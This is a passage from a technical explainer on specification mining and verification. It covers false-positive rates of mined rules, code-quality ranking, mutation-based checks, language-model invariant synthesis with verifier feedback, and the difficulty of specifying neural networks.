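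They also tried the method on an industrial model of a diesel engine's air supply, with more than 4,000 components. They first looked for the highest pressure that the intake could reach. The search refuted the first seven candidates but could not refute the eighth, and this took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. They then asked how soon the pressure settles close to its target. The settling time in the candidate rule kept growing until it almost reached the end of the simulation, and the error was still larger than the designers allowed. The search had found an input that made the pressure oscillate without settling. The designers confirmed that this was a bug, and the cause was a wrong value in a lookup table.

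## Checking whether a mined specification is right

The diesel engine's designers knew how the intake pressure was supposed to behave, so they could confirm that the mined settling time pointed to a bug. Users of other miners often know less and have far more candidate specifications to judge. *Automated API Property Inference Techniques* (Robillard, Bodden and colleagues, 2013) surveyed more than 60 methods for inferring how programs use a library. The evaluations of these methods varied so much in style and thoroughness that the survey doesn't report each one systematically. It distinguishes a pattern, which is a common way to use a library, from a rule, which is a required way. Miners find patterns, and someone then has to check which of them are rules.

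### Why most candidates are false

A miner can classify most candidates correctly and still return mostly false rules, because false candidates far outnumber true ones. Suppose a library has 200 functions and the template is "every A is followed by B". This gives 200 × 199 = 39,800 candidates. If 40 of them are true requirements, and the miner accepts 95% of the true candidates and rejects 95% of the false ones, it accepts 38 true rules and 1,988 of the 39,760 false candidates. Of the 2,026 rules it returns, 98% are false.

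In general, let t be the share of candidates that are true, a the share of true candidates that the miner accepts, and b the share of false candidates that it accepts. The share of returned rules that are true is then

ta / (ta + (1 − t)b)

In the example, t is about 0.001, so b matters far more than a. Raising a to 100% would add only two true rules. For half of the output to be true, b would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. For the same reason, Ernst and colleagues recommended a much stricter limit for Daikon's filter than the one they used. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because a miner that returned nothing would classify about 99.9% of the candidates correctly.

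The term "false positive rate" can mean b, which is 5% in the example, or the share of the output that is false, which is 98%. *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (Le Goues and Weimer, 2009) uses the second sense and puts the rate for earlier miners at 90 to 99%. One of those miners, Engler and colleagues' ranking by z, returned 2,521 candidates on seven Java programs when no person picked out the important functions. Of these, 13 were real rules.

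### Code-quality signals

Le Goues and Weimer blamed these rates largely on treating all code as equally good evidence. Code that breaks a real rule contains a bug, so it should look worse in other ways too, but there is no reason to expect this of code that breaks a false rule.

Their follow-up paper, *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (2012), gives an example from ptolemy2, a design-modelling program. Ranking by z places two candidates close together in a list of 655. One is a real rule, that getReadAccess must be followed by doneReading. The other, that isConstant must be followed by isEvaluated, is false, because a correct program can call the first without the second. The code paths that obey and break the two rules differ clearly:

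| Measure | Real rule: obeying paths | Real rule: breaking paths | False rule: obeying paths | False rule: breaking paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance that the path runs | 39% | 4% | 31% | 58% |
| Highest readability score, from 0 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Average revision of last change, out of 29,324 | 15,387 | 20,884 | 25,189 | 19,238 |

The code that breaks the real rule is rarely run, and it is harder to read and more recently changed than the code that follows the rule. All three differences are reversed for the false rule.

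The 2009 miner combined measures like these with several others, including whether programmers had copied the code and how many paths the surrounding method contained. It also counted how often the code obeyed each rule, which brought the total to more than 30 numbers per candidate. Le Goues and Weimer used linear regression to learn a weight for each number from candidates that people had labelled real or false, and set a cutoff on the weighted sum. One version balanced precision, the share of returned rules that are real, against recall, the share of known real rules that the miner returns. The other aimed only for precision.

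They compared both with Engler and colleagues' ranking and with an earlier miner by Weimer and Necula, which had already taken into account that programmers often make mistakes in error-handling code. The seven programs had 866,000 lines in total:

| Miner | Real rules | False rules | False share | Methods that broke a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engler and colleagues | 13 | 2,508 | 99% | 50 |
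| Weimer and Necula | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| Balanced version | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| Precise version | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

The precise version found less than a third as many real rules as Weimer and Necula's miner, but those rules exposed more than half as many violations. A user inspecting its output would find over 12 violations per candidate rule, compared with less than one for the older miner.

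These results need some caution because five rules from one program, hibernate, account for 153 of the precise version's 265 violations, and Le Goues and Weimer decided themselves which rules were real. To check for overfitting, they repeatedly trained the miner on nine tenths of the candidates, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. Both parts could include candidates from the same program, so the check doesn't show how well the weights would work on a new program.

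The follow-up used 12 programs with more than 1.5 million lines and got similar results, with 63% false rules for the balanced version and 3% for the precise one. In 2009, the best signal was how often a path was likely to run, but in 2012 it was how often and how recently the code had changed. Whether the last person to edit the code was a frequent contributor also mattered in 2012, though it had made no difference in 2009. Le Goues and Weimer attribute this difference in the contributor result to the larger set of programs and to examining more paths in each method.

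Another experiment in the 2009 paper helps explain the improvement. Weimer and Necula's miner found the same 75 real rules when given only the 60% of paths that scored best on code quality, but only 56 when given a random 60%. Even with the best quarter of the paths, 89% of its output was false. Choosing better paths therefore reduced the amount of code to analyze but did little to reduce the share of false rules. The large drop in false rules came from using code quality to judge the candidate rules themselves.

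### Checking against a reference, new traces or the code

In all these tables, a person decided whether a rule was real. A more objective test is to compare the miner's output with an existing specification, as Ernst and colleagues did with Gries's textbook and Yang and colleagues did with the rules of Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier. This comparison can also show which rules the miner missed. But few programs have such a reference, and the reference may be incomplete. Gries had left out the upper limit on n, so a strict comparison would have counted Daikon's condition about the array's length as a mistake. Without a complete reference, recall depends on which rules are counted as the full set. Le Goues and Weimer used all the real rules found so far, because nobody can list every real rule of a large program.

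Another test is to run the mined state machine on new traces. If it rejects many correct ones, it is too narrow. It could still be too broad even if it accepts them all, since a machine that accepts every possible sequence would do the same. Measuring precision requires sequences that are known to be wrong, and a working program produces few of those. New traces from the same source as the old ones also tend to share their peculiarities, as with the random arrays whose elements always lay between −100 and 100.

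Proving a mined specification against the code covers runs that nobody recorded, but it doesn't show that the program does what it should. ESC/Java verified 96% of Daikon's conditions, which is evidence only that Daikon described those programs correctly.

Keeping only the rules that a verifier can prove also makes it harder to find bugs. The network server with the early exit breaks the rule that it must close every socket, so a verifier would reject that rule. A miner that kept only proved rules would discard every rule that could expose a bug in the program it analyzed. The remaining rules could still catch mistakes in later versions or in other programs.

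### Breaking the rule on purpose

*Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) proposed a test that comes closer to checking what a program should do. It defines a rule as true if the program must follow it to be correct. If they can break the rule and the program still works, the rule is false.

One tool checks mined rules about the order of calls in Java programs. It first runs the program's tests to check that they pass and that they use the calls in the rule. It then delays one call just long enough to break the rule, and runs the tests again. In one example, the mined rule required a program to call reset before execute. The program crashed when reset was delayed, which supports the rule. Another rule required setArchive before setSymbolicLink. The tests passed with the order reversed, so the rule was false, although a verifier could prove it for any program that always makes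 the calls in that order.

In a third example, a program generated bytecode, the instructions that Java's virtual machine executes. Delaying a call to loadThis caused no immediate error, so a check of the class alone would have missed the problem. But the program produced invalid bytecode, and a much later test failed.

Gabel and Su applied the tool to 7,848 mined rules from a collection of widely used Java programs, and most took less than two minutes each to check. The method depends on the tests, which it uses in place of a complete specification. If the tests are weak, a program may pass them even after the tool has broken a true rule. A false rule can look true if moving the call disturbs something else. The result may also apply only to the program tested. If every part of a program happens to need a list's size before it reads an element, the tool will report that this order is necessary,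 although many other programs don't need it.

Some rules are impossible to break by moving calls, for example because one method always calls the other. Gabel and Su's tool classifies these as unimportant, since a programmer couldn't break them either. *Extracting Significant Specifications from Mining through Mutation Testing* (Nguyen and Khoo, 2011) had also proposed deliberately changing programs to separate significant mined rules from the rest.

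### Counting bugs and false alarms

People who want a rule for finding bugs can check how many bugs it finds. Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good are the Specs?*, did this for rules about Java's standard library. They ran the tests of 200 open-source projects while a tool called JavaMOP checked for violations. Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs during Runtime*, describe the experiment in more detail and repeat it on 18 larger projects.

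Other researchers had written 182 of the rules by hand from Java's official documentation. Another 17 came from a set of 223 mined rules. Legunsen and colleagues had rejected the other 206 after a brief inspection, for reasons such as being too large to understand or imposing an order on unrelated calls. At least two people examined most of the violations:

| Rules | Violations inspected | Bugs | False alarms | False share | Rules that found a bug |
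|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 652 | 110 | 530 | 83% | 11 of 182 |
| Mined | 200 | 4 | 186 | 98% | 3 of 17 |

The remaining violations were too hard to classify. The handwritten rules had already exposed three of the four bugs that the mined rules found. On the 18 larger projects, where the researchers used only handwritten rules, about 86% of the 742 violations were false alarms.

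These percentages count violations instead of rules, so they can't be compared directly with Le Goues and Weimer's. A true rule can produce many harmless violations, and a false one may produce none.

Legunsen and colleagues reported their findings to the projects' developers. Of the 17 mining papers they examined, only two had done this, though seven gave false-alarm rates, which ranged from 0 to 74%. Merging duplicates reduced their 114 violations to 97 bugs, two of which developers had already fixed. Developers accepted fixes for 76 of the other 95, rejected three, and had not yet decided on 16. Acceptance is a fairly generous standard, since one developer accepted a fix while doubting that it was necessary. The violations were also unevenly distributed, with the date library joda-time accounting for 40 of the 110 that came from handwritten rules. Of those 40, 33 were in its test code.

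The most frequently violated rule, a standard example in papers about mining, concerns iterators, which step through a collection one element at a time. A program must call hasNext, which reports whether any elements are left, before it calls next. Of the 154 violations of it that the researchers could classify, 150 were false alarms. The program often had another way of knowing that an element was there, such as having checked the list's size, so calling hasNext first is common but not required. Two other rules, which forbid trying to close a data stream redundantly, caused about a fifth of all false alarms. Closing a stream twice may suggest that the programmer misunderstood the library, but it did no harm in these programs.

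Each of the two initial reviewers needed between 4 and 54 minutes per violation, and the inspections, fixes and correspondence with developers took an estimated 1,200 hours in total.

A bug count is also little help in judging a rule that every program obeys. In the first experiment, 119 of the handwritten rules were never violated, so they could not add to the count. Some of them may still be correct requirements, useful in documentation or in a proof.

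### How well people judge mined conditions

Most of these methods rely on human judgement at some point. Nimmer and Ernst's participants usually found Daikon's wrong conditions easy to remove, but ESC/Java pointed them out. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) tested people who had no such help.

The participants were 30 students at two South Korean universities. Each received a printout of one of three Java classes with 84 to 127 conditions from Daikon, and had 35 or 60 minutes to mark the conditions as correct or incorrect. Daikon had used 1,000 randomly generated tests per class, and 65% to 83% of its conditions were correct. The students had to judge only whether a condition matched what the code currently did, not what the programmer had intended, so their task was easier than deciding whether to use a condition as a requirement.

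They still misjudged, on average, 9% to 32% of the correct conditions and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the university. One misleading condition came from the array-based stack, StackAr. Its method top returns the newest element, or null if the stack is empty. Daikon reported that the result is null exactly when the stack is empty. This is wrong because a program can put null on the stack as an element, and top will then return null from a stack that isn't empty.

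The StackAr results from one of the universities show that such a review can achieve little. Of the 85 conditions, 55 were correct and 30 were not. On average, students identified 74.5% of the correct ones as correct and 41.4% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Someone who judged every condition at those rates would keep 41 correct conditions and about 18 incorrect ones. This would raise the correct share only from 65% to 70% and discard 14 correct conditions.

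Staats and colleagues could not explain why some students did better than others. Grades, programming experience and the complexity of the conditions were all poor predictors. The researchers' own answers may also contain a few errors. They found no verifier that worked on these classes, so they relied on extensive random testing and examined the remaining conditions themselves.

Programmers who know the code and can run it would probably judge specifications more accurately than students with a printout, and researchers who label mined rules have more time than the students. But published false-positive rates depend on the same kind of judgement, and Le Goues and Weimer acknowledge that they may have mislabelled some candidates.

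### When false rules do less harm

The harm false rules do depends partly on how many of them a person has to read. If the miner in the first example could rank its 2,026 rules so that most of the 38 true ones were among the first 100, a user could read those 100 and ignore the rest, as Engler and colleagues did with their ranked violations. The user would then miss any true rules further down. Similarly, Le Goues and Weimer's precise version returned only 20 real rules, compared with 49 for the balanced version.

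A rule can be useful even when it is incomplete or partly wrong. Legunsen and colleagues found 110 bugs with handwritten rules, half of them with a single rule about output streams, which may hold data back before passing it on. The rule requires a program to flush the stream, which forces the data out, before it reads the result. Of the rule's 123 violations, 68 were false alarms. The rule didn't cover some valid ways of flushing a stream, and this flaw led to one of the three fixes that developers rejected.

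Even a false condition can help by exposing a gap in the tests, as when Daikon's report that a Java list never contained null led Nimmer and Ernst to discover a crash. Similarly, Daikon reported the condition about StackAr only because none of the 1,000 random tests had read a null element from the top of a stack. A programmer who noticed this could add the missing test, and Daikon would then drop the condition. But the programmer would first have to recognize that the condition was false, and most students in the Korean study misjudged this kind of condition.

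## Letting a language model propose and a verifier check

Houdini, Daikon and Texada can only propose conditions that fit their templates. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can write a condition in any form the verifier's language allows, and it can use the names and comments in the code. Its proposals are often wrong, so in current tools a verifier tries to prove each invariant or contract the model proposes. If the proof fails, the tool adds the error message to the model's next prompt and tries again, until a proof succeeds or it reaches its limit on attempts. ICE uses a similar loop, with a learning algorithm in place of the language model.

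The meaning of a successful proof depends on who wrote the goal. Suppose someone requires y to be 100 at the end of the two-variable loop, and the model has to supply only the invariant. If it proposes "x equals y, and y is at most 100", the verifier can confirm that the invariant is inductive and proves the goal, so nobody has to judge the invariant itself.

But if the model also writes the goal, it might propose "y is at least 0 at the end", and the verifier would accept this too. The proof shows that the program meets the condition, but not that anyone wanted the condition or that it is strong enough to be useful.

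### Early work

In *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?*, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried to predict invariants from code without running it. According to *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025), they further trained language models on Java programs annotated with Daikon's output. The best version went through a program in order, predicting one invariant at a time. Its predictions were about as good as those of a dynamic tool with five traces. However, the training data contained only likely invariants, so the model was also learning to imitate any accidental ones.

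Lahiri and colleagues started instead from comments, which may record what the programmer wanted. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), they asked models to translate a method's description into a postcondition that can be checked as the program runs.

*SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added a verifier. The tool prompts a model for the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants of a Java program, then gives the model one verification error at a time, with written advice for common kinds of error. Ma and colleagues noticed that the model's failed conditions were often nearly right, so if the model can't correct them, the tool makes small changes to them and searches for a combination that the verifier accepts.

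In one example from Ma and colleagues, a method searches an array for two numbers with a given sum. Houdini and Daikon found only simple facts about the method as a whole, such as that the array is not null. SpecGen found that the elements at the two returned positions add up to the target, and that no such pair exists if the method returns an empty array. SpecGen produced verifiable specifications for 279 of 385 programs, compared with 247 for the best earlier tool based on a language model and 98 for Houdini. Ma and colleagues set out to describe what programs actually do, so some of these specifications may describe bugs.

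### Supplying a missing invariant

Akhond and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 210 loops with given postconditions. With 50 attempts per loop, GPT-4o found a sufficient invariant for 40% of the loops, and written instructions raised this to 49%. Solved examples helped much more, raising the rate to 76% on their own and 78% with instructions. The loops came from problems for which an earlier study had found a valid invariant, so the rates would probably be lower on an unselected set.

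The researchers also asked for conditions that had to pass only one of the three checks. GPT-4o succeeded on 45% of the problems when the condition only had to hold on entry, on 40% when it only had to imply the postcondition, and on 15% when it only had to remain true after one pass through the loop. In the two-variable loop, "y is at most 100" fails this last check.

The models repaired at most 16% of their failed invariants, even when the researchers gave them error messages showing which values had broken the condition.

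Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, looked for more useful feedback. One of their examples takes a positive number m and adds or subtracts 1 unpredictably on each pass:

```
a := 0;  j := 1
while j ≤ m:
    a := a + 1  or  a := a − 1
    j := j + 1
```

The goal is to prove that a ends between −m and m. GPT-4o proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j is at least 1. Both conditions are inductive, but they don't prove the goal. When the loop ends, they imply only that j is greater than m, so j could still be m + 5 and a could be m + 4. The missing condition is that j never exceeds m + 1.

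When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the condition on `a` with the goal. The goal is not inductive, because a pass through the loop that starts with `a` equal to `m` can raise `a` to `m + 1`.

Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model to write out its proof that the invariants imply the goal. A language model translates the steps into logical implications, and an automatic solver checks each one. In this example, the solver rejected the step from "j is greater than m" to "j equals m + 1". After LORIS returned this error, the model added the missing bound. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs, and 47 of 50 others with non-linear properties. The method handles programs with a single loop. Its benchmarks differ from Akhond and colleagues', so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the feedback.

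*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly checks whether each invariant the model proposes helps to prove the goal. This is simpler than the approach of earlier tools, which did a lot of processing to extract something usable from a model's output. On 866 problems derived from a software verification competition, Quokka consistently outperformed earlier verifiers based on language models. Fine-tuning the models and sampling several answers both improved its results.

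Small models can also do this work after training. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, trained two models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so that users wouldn't have to send their code to another company. They started with 1,600 verified Dafny programs and damaged the invariants with 26 kinds of edit. In one program, the invariant requires a position in a list to be at least 0 and at most the list's length, and the edit requires it to be less than the length. The new condition fails on entry if the list is empty, and after the last pass otherwise. Each training example paired a damaged invariant and Dafny's error message with the original invariant. They made further examples by deleting the invariant.

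King and Koutavas then removed the loop invariants from 472 other Dafny programs that need them and asked the models to restore them:

| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts per method, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, untrained for the task | 8.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best trained version | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained for the task | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 53.6% | 54.4% |

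Training helped far more than feedback. Training only on the examples with deleted invariants produced most of the improvement, bringing Gemma to 44.3% on the first attempt. Adding examples with damaged invariants helped further, but it also meant about seven times as many training steps, which may account for part of the gain.

The models could change only the invariants, so they could not make a proof easier by weakening the postcondition. A model that writes its own postconditions could do this.

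### Letting the model write the specification

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces Daikon's templates with a language model but still checks the proposed conditions against recorded behaviour. Its tool, Oca, gives the model a method and its context, inserts the conditions the model proposes into the program, and runs the project's tests. Oca reports every condition that ran at least once and was never false, so the invariants are likely but not proved.

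For example, a method in Spring, a popular Java framework, converts a collection to another type but returns it unchanged if it already has a suitable type. Oca reported exactly this rule, while Daikon reported only that the method did not change a certain field.

Because Oca's conditions can call the program's own methods, checking one can change the program's state or never finish. Oca disables conditions that make a test fail or appear to hang, but a state change that doesn't make any test fail can still distort the results.

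| Measure | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| False conditions in an inspected sample | 18% | 76% |
| Real bugs exposed, of 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Running time | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Disk space | 27 GB | 827 GB |

A model that can read the code of inc is unlikely to propose "y is 1", which probably explains part of the difference in false conditions. But a condition counts as false here only if some possible run violates it, so a condition that is always true counts in the tool's favour even if it is useless.

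Model-written conditions can also capture what the code should do. *SemLoc* (2026) compares ways of finding the faulty line in a program that fails some of its tests. Using conditions written by language models ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, while using Daikon's conditions did so in 3.8%. Daikon produced 23 times as many conditions, but it could only generalize from the tests that passed. The models were also given the failing tests, which contain information about the intended result. For both models tested, adding Daikon's conditions to the model's own lowered accuracy.

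Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, measured how much it helps to know the right condition in advance. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs in four software projects, each of which broke a rule that the code was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 had to find an input that made the faulty and corrected versions behave differently. It received the faulty code either alone or with the broken rule:

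| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Attempting an informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The gap somewhat overstates how hard it is to infer a rule, because giving the model the one rule that the code breaks also shows it where to look. Newer models do better when given only the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs this way, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may be memory, since the more recent models recalled most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. But of the nine bugs that no model recognized, the three models found zero, one and five, respectively.

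### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that a processor runs. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project and the proofs ran to 180 million lines. Rocq, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid, checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them.

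The properties came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 of these tests, the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. Claude translated the tests into formal statements, as the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна reports in *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. So the people who wrote the tests had largely chosen what to prove, and Claude wrote it in Rocq's language and found the proofs.

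Most of these properties need no mining because they apply to every program. The exception is the assertions, which a programmer can use to state what a particular library should do. Proving even the general properties goes well beyond testing. For example, one of the bugs that Claude found, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

The theorems cover only what the tests check. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture would satisfy "no crash, memory error or failed assertion" unless an assertion examined the picture. Claude also repaired some of the libraries and proved the same theorem about the repaired versions, but the theorem would still hold if a repair made a library refuse valid files. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program running on models of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

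In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see the specification as the bottleneck, as Lahiri does, but they also include the choice of a model of the system. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but the division of work in Anthropic's project supports their view.

### Useless specifications that pass

A verifier accepts any specification that is always true. Before Arvan and colleagues improved their prompts, the model proposed conditions such as "this type is assignable to that one, or it is not". It also proposed "the source is null or an object", which only repeats a declaration in the code. Simple filters can remove some of these conditions, but others are harder to recognize.

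For example, if no input satisfies a method's precondition, any postcondition is provable because there are no cases to check. Dafny reports the problem only if another method calls that method.

A specification can also repeat the code. If a method returns −x when x is negative and x otherwise, the model can write that as the postcondition. This describes the method completely, but if the programmer had forgotten the minus sign, the postcondition would omit it too, and the proof would still succeed.

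A common test for weak specifications is to break the program on purpose and see whether the verifier notices. The altered programs are called mutants. (King and Koutavas altered the invariants instead, to produce training data.) The table shows what happens to three mutants of the absolute-value method under five specifications that the original method satisfies:

| Specification | Always returns x | Always returns 0 | Adds 1 when x is not negative |
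|---|---|---|---|
| The result is negative or it is not | passes | passes | passes |
| If x is both above and below 0, the result is 7 | passes | passes | passes |
| The result is at least 0 | fails | passes | passes |
| The result is at least 0, and is either x or −x | fails | fails | fails |
| The result is −x if x is negative, and x otherwise | fails | fails | fails |

The first two specifications are useless because every mutant passes. The third catches only one mistake. A passing mutant doesn't always reveal a weakness, though. If the edit changes "x is negative" to "x is at most 0", the method returns the same result for every input, so the mutant should pass. King and Koutavas note that no algorithm can identify all such harmless edits.

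The last row shows a more serious limit. The copied specification gets a perfect score, and would get one even if the code were wrong. If the original method always returned x, the copied postcondition would be "the result is x". This postcondition would score as strong because it rejects the other mutants, but it would also reject the correct method.

Even a specification that captures part of the intention can leave much of a program's behavior unspecified. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* examines a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. One of the main theorems about this version is that compressing any data under 1 GB and then decompressing it returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the library's own compressor didn't produce,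 such as one an attacker made by hand. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security.

To test whether a specification captures what the programmer intended, a researcher needs information from outside the current code. Real bug fixes provide some, because a person has decided which version is right. A good postcondition should hold for the fixed version and fail for the faulty one. The postconditions that Lahiri and colleagues generated from comments could catch 64 historical bugs in large Java projects this way. Unlike mutants, this test can expose a specification copied from faulty code, but it covers only mistakes that somebody has already found and fixed.

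## What changes when the target is a trained network

So far, miners have worked on code that people wrote. A training algorithm produces a neural network instead, but the network is still a fixed calculation, and most of what a miner uses in a program has a counterpart in it. For a feed-forward network with ReLU neurons, the parts match up as follows:

| In a program | In a feed-forward ReLU network |
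|---|---|
| Program text | Weights and biases |
| Variable | One number in the input, or one neuron's output |
| "If" statement | A neuron, which is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise |
| Path through the code | Activation pattern, a list of which neurons are on or off |
| Program point | Layer |
| Trace of one run | Vector of activations, the outputs of all neurons for one input |
| Precondition and postcondition | Condition on the input and condition on the output |
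| Loop invariant | None, because the network has no loops |

An activation pattern may leave some neurons unconstrained, and it then covers several paths at once.

The two small networks from Bollig show why a pattern works like a path. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to one linear formula. The first network computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). If both inputs are positive and a is larger, the first two neurons are on and the output is (a − b) + b, which is a. If b is larger, only the second neuron is on and the output is b.

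The second network's weights are harder to interpret, but the same calculation works. For positive inputs, only three patterns can occur:

| Inputs | Neurons on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| b is greater than a | first and second | 0.997b − 0.005a + 0.07 |
| b is between about 0.09a and a | all three | 0.994a − 0.002b + 0.07 |
| b is less than about 0.09a | first and third | 1.078a − 0.951b + 0.07 |

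The first two formulas come close to the larger input. The third explains why this network returns 107.9 for the inputs 100 and 0.

### Checking without loops

A feed-forward network runs each layer once and stops, so a proof about it needs no loop invariant, and abstract interpretation needs no widening. The undecidability result that rules out a perfect method for programs doesn't apply either, because it depends on programs that may run forever. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) nevertheless argues that verifying any non-trivial property of a network is undecidable because a network is a program. For ReLU networks, Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any property built from linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The algorithm translates the network into a formula of the same kind, in which each ReLU becomes a choice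 between two cases, on and off.

Each added neuron can double the number of activation patterns, so three neurons have up to 8 and 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns can't occur. For example, b and −b in the first small network are never both positive. Everything is linear within one pattern, so linear programming can search it efficiently for a violation, and the difficulty comes from the number of patterns.

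Finding an input that satisfies given linear conditions on a network's input and output is NP-complete. Running the network is a quick way to check a proposed input, but no known algorithm always finds a satisfying one quickly. The proof uses a network to encode the puzzle of finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "p or q or r". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) is 0 when all three values are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up these results, and the sum equals the number of conditions only if all of them hold. Extra neurons exclude fractions, because ReLU(p − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − p) equals 0.5 only when p is 0 or 1. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Proving that no violating input exists is correspondingly hard.

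These results don't cover every kind of network. If neurons can also use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, decidability depends on a problem about the exponential function that was still open in April 2026. Recurrent networks apply the same layer to each item in a sequence, which reintroduces the loop, and even basic questions about them are undecidable.

In practice, verifiers avoid examining every pattern by calculating bounds for many patterns at once. Suppose a and b are both between 0 and 1 in the first small network. Interval analysis finds that the first two neurons each output between 0 and 1 and the third outputs 0, so the result is between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1. The bound is too loose because, as with loops, interval analysis treats each quantity separately and doesn't account for the fact that a − b must be small when b is large. If the verifier keeps linear formulas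 and splits on whether the first neuron is on, the output is a when it is on and b when it is off, and neither exceeds 1.

The best tools in a yearly competition work this way, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. Some tasks concerned ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu task. When researchers first verified these networks, a single property took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished.

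The size of the largest network in the competition is a poor guide to what verifiers can prove about current language models, which are far larger and more complicated. That network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let only a single pixel change. The competition also included two vision transformers, which process images with the kind of architecture that language models use for text. They had two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

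The tools can also be wrong. In the main track, three of the seven tools together returned 62 incorrect or unsupported results, although 55 of these came from a tool that samples inputs and doesn't prove its answers.

### What the weights leave out

A verifier needs a property to check, but most of the clues that miners use to find properties in software are missing from a network. Perracotta narrowed down its rules by comparing function names, and language models use names and comments to infer what code is for. A network's individual weights have no such names or comments, and no programmer chose their values.

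The inputs are less informative too. Daikon's templates work because a variable such as an array's length means the same thing in every run. A pixel may belong to a stop sign in one photograph and to the sky in the next, so "Pixel 300 is darker than pixel 301" could hold in every recorded image without revealing anything about the task. There are also far more candidate properties to check. The largest classifier in the competition takes 150,528 input numbers, which form more than 11 billion pairs.

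The assumption that common behaviour is correct also loses much of its justification. In Linux, many programmers who presumably understood the rules applied them in separate pieces of code, so a rare deviation was probably a mistake. In a network, one calculation produces every output, so a fault in it recurs whenever the same conditions arise.

Bollig's second network can test the assumption, if we suppose that the network should return the larger of its two inputs, a and b. If we draw a and b at random between 0 and 100, the output is within 1 of the larger input about 97% of the time. A miner with a template for this rule could accept the rule and correctly flag the other 3% as violations. The assumption works here only because someone supplied the right template and inputs that cause errors were rare in the sample.

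Suppose b is 0 in every recorded run and a is positive. The output is then always 1.078a + 0.07, a rule with 100% confidence. A miner that looked at each activation pattern separately would have the same problem even with random inputs, because it would find three formulas that never fail, with nothing to mark the third as a mistake.

An image classifier that always misclassified snow-covered stop signs as speed limit signs would be consistent in its error. Correct classifications could outnumber these errors only under a rule that covers all stop signs, and stating that rule requires a definition of a stop sign.

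### The missing definition

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, describe specifying a neural network as a chicken-and-egg problem. People use machine learning because they can't write down a precise definition of the task, but they need one to verify the result. Bollig makes the same point about an animal classifier, arguing that anyone who could define mathematically when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network.

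The dilemma is less severe for some networks. "The larger of two numbers" is easy to define, and the ACAS Xu networks come with ten written properties. Correct behavior on images and text is much harder to define. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason verification research has concentrated on local robustness, which doesn't require a definition of the classes.

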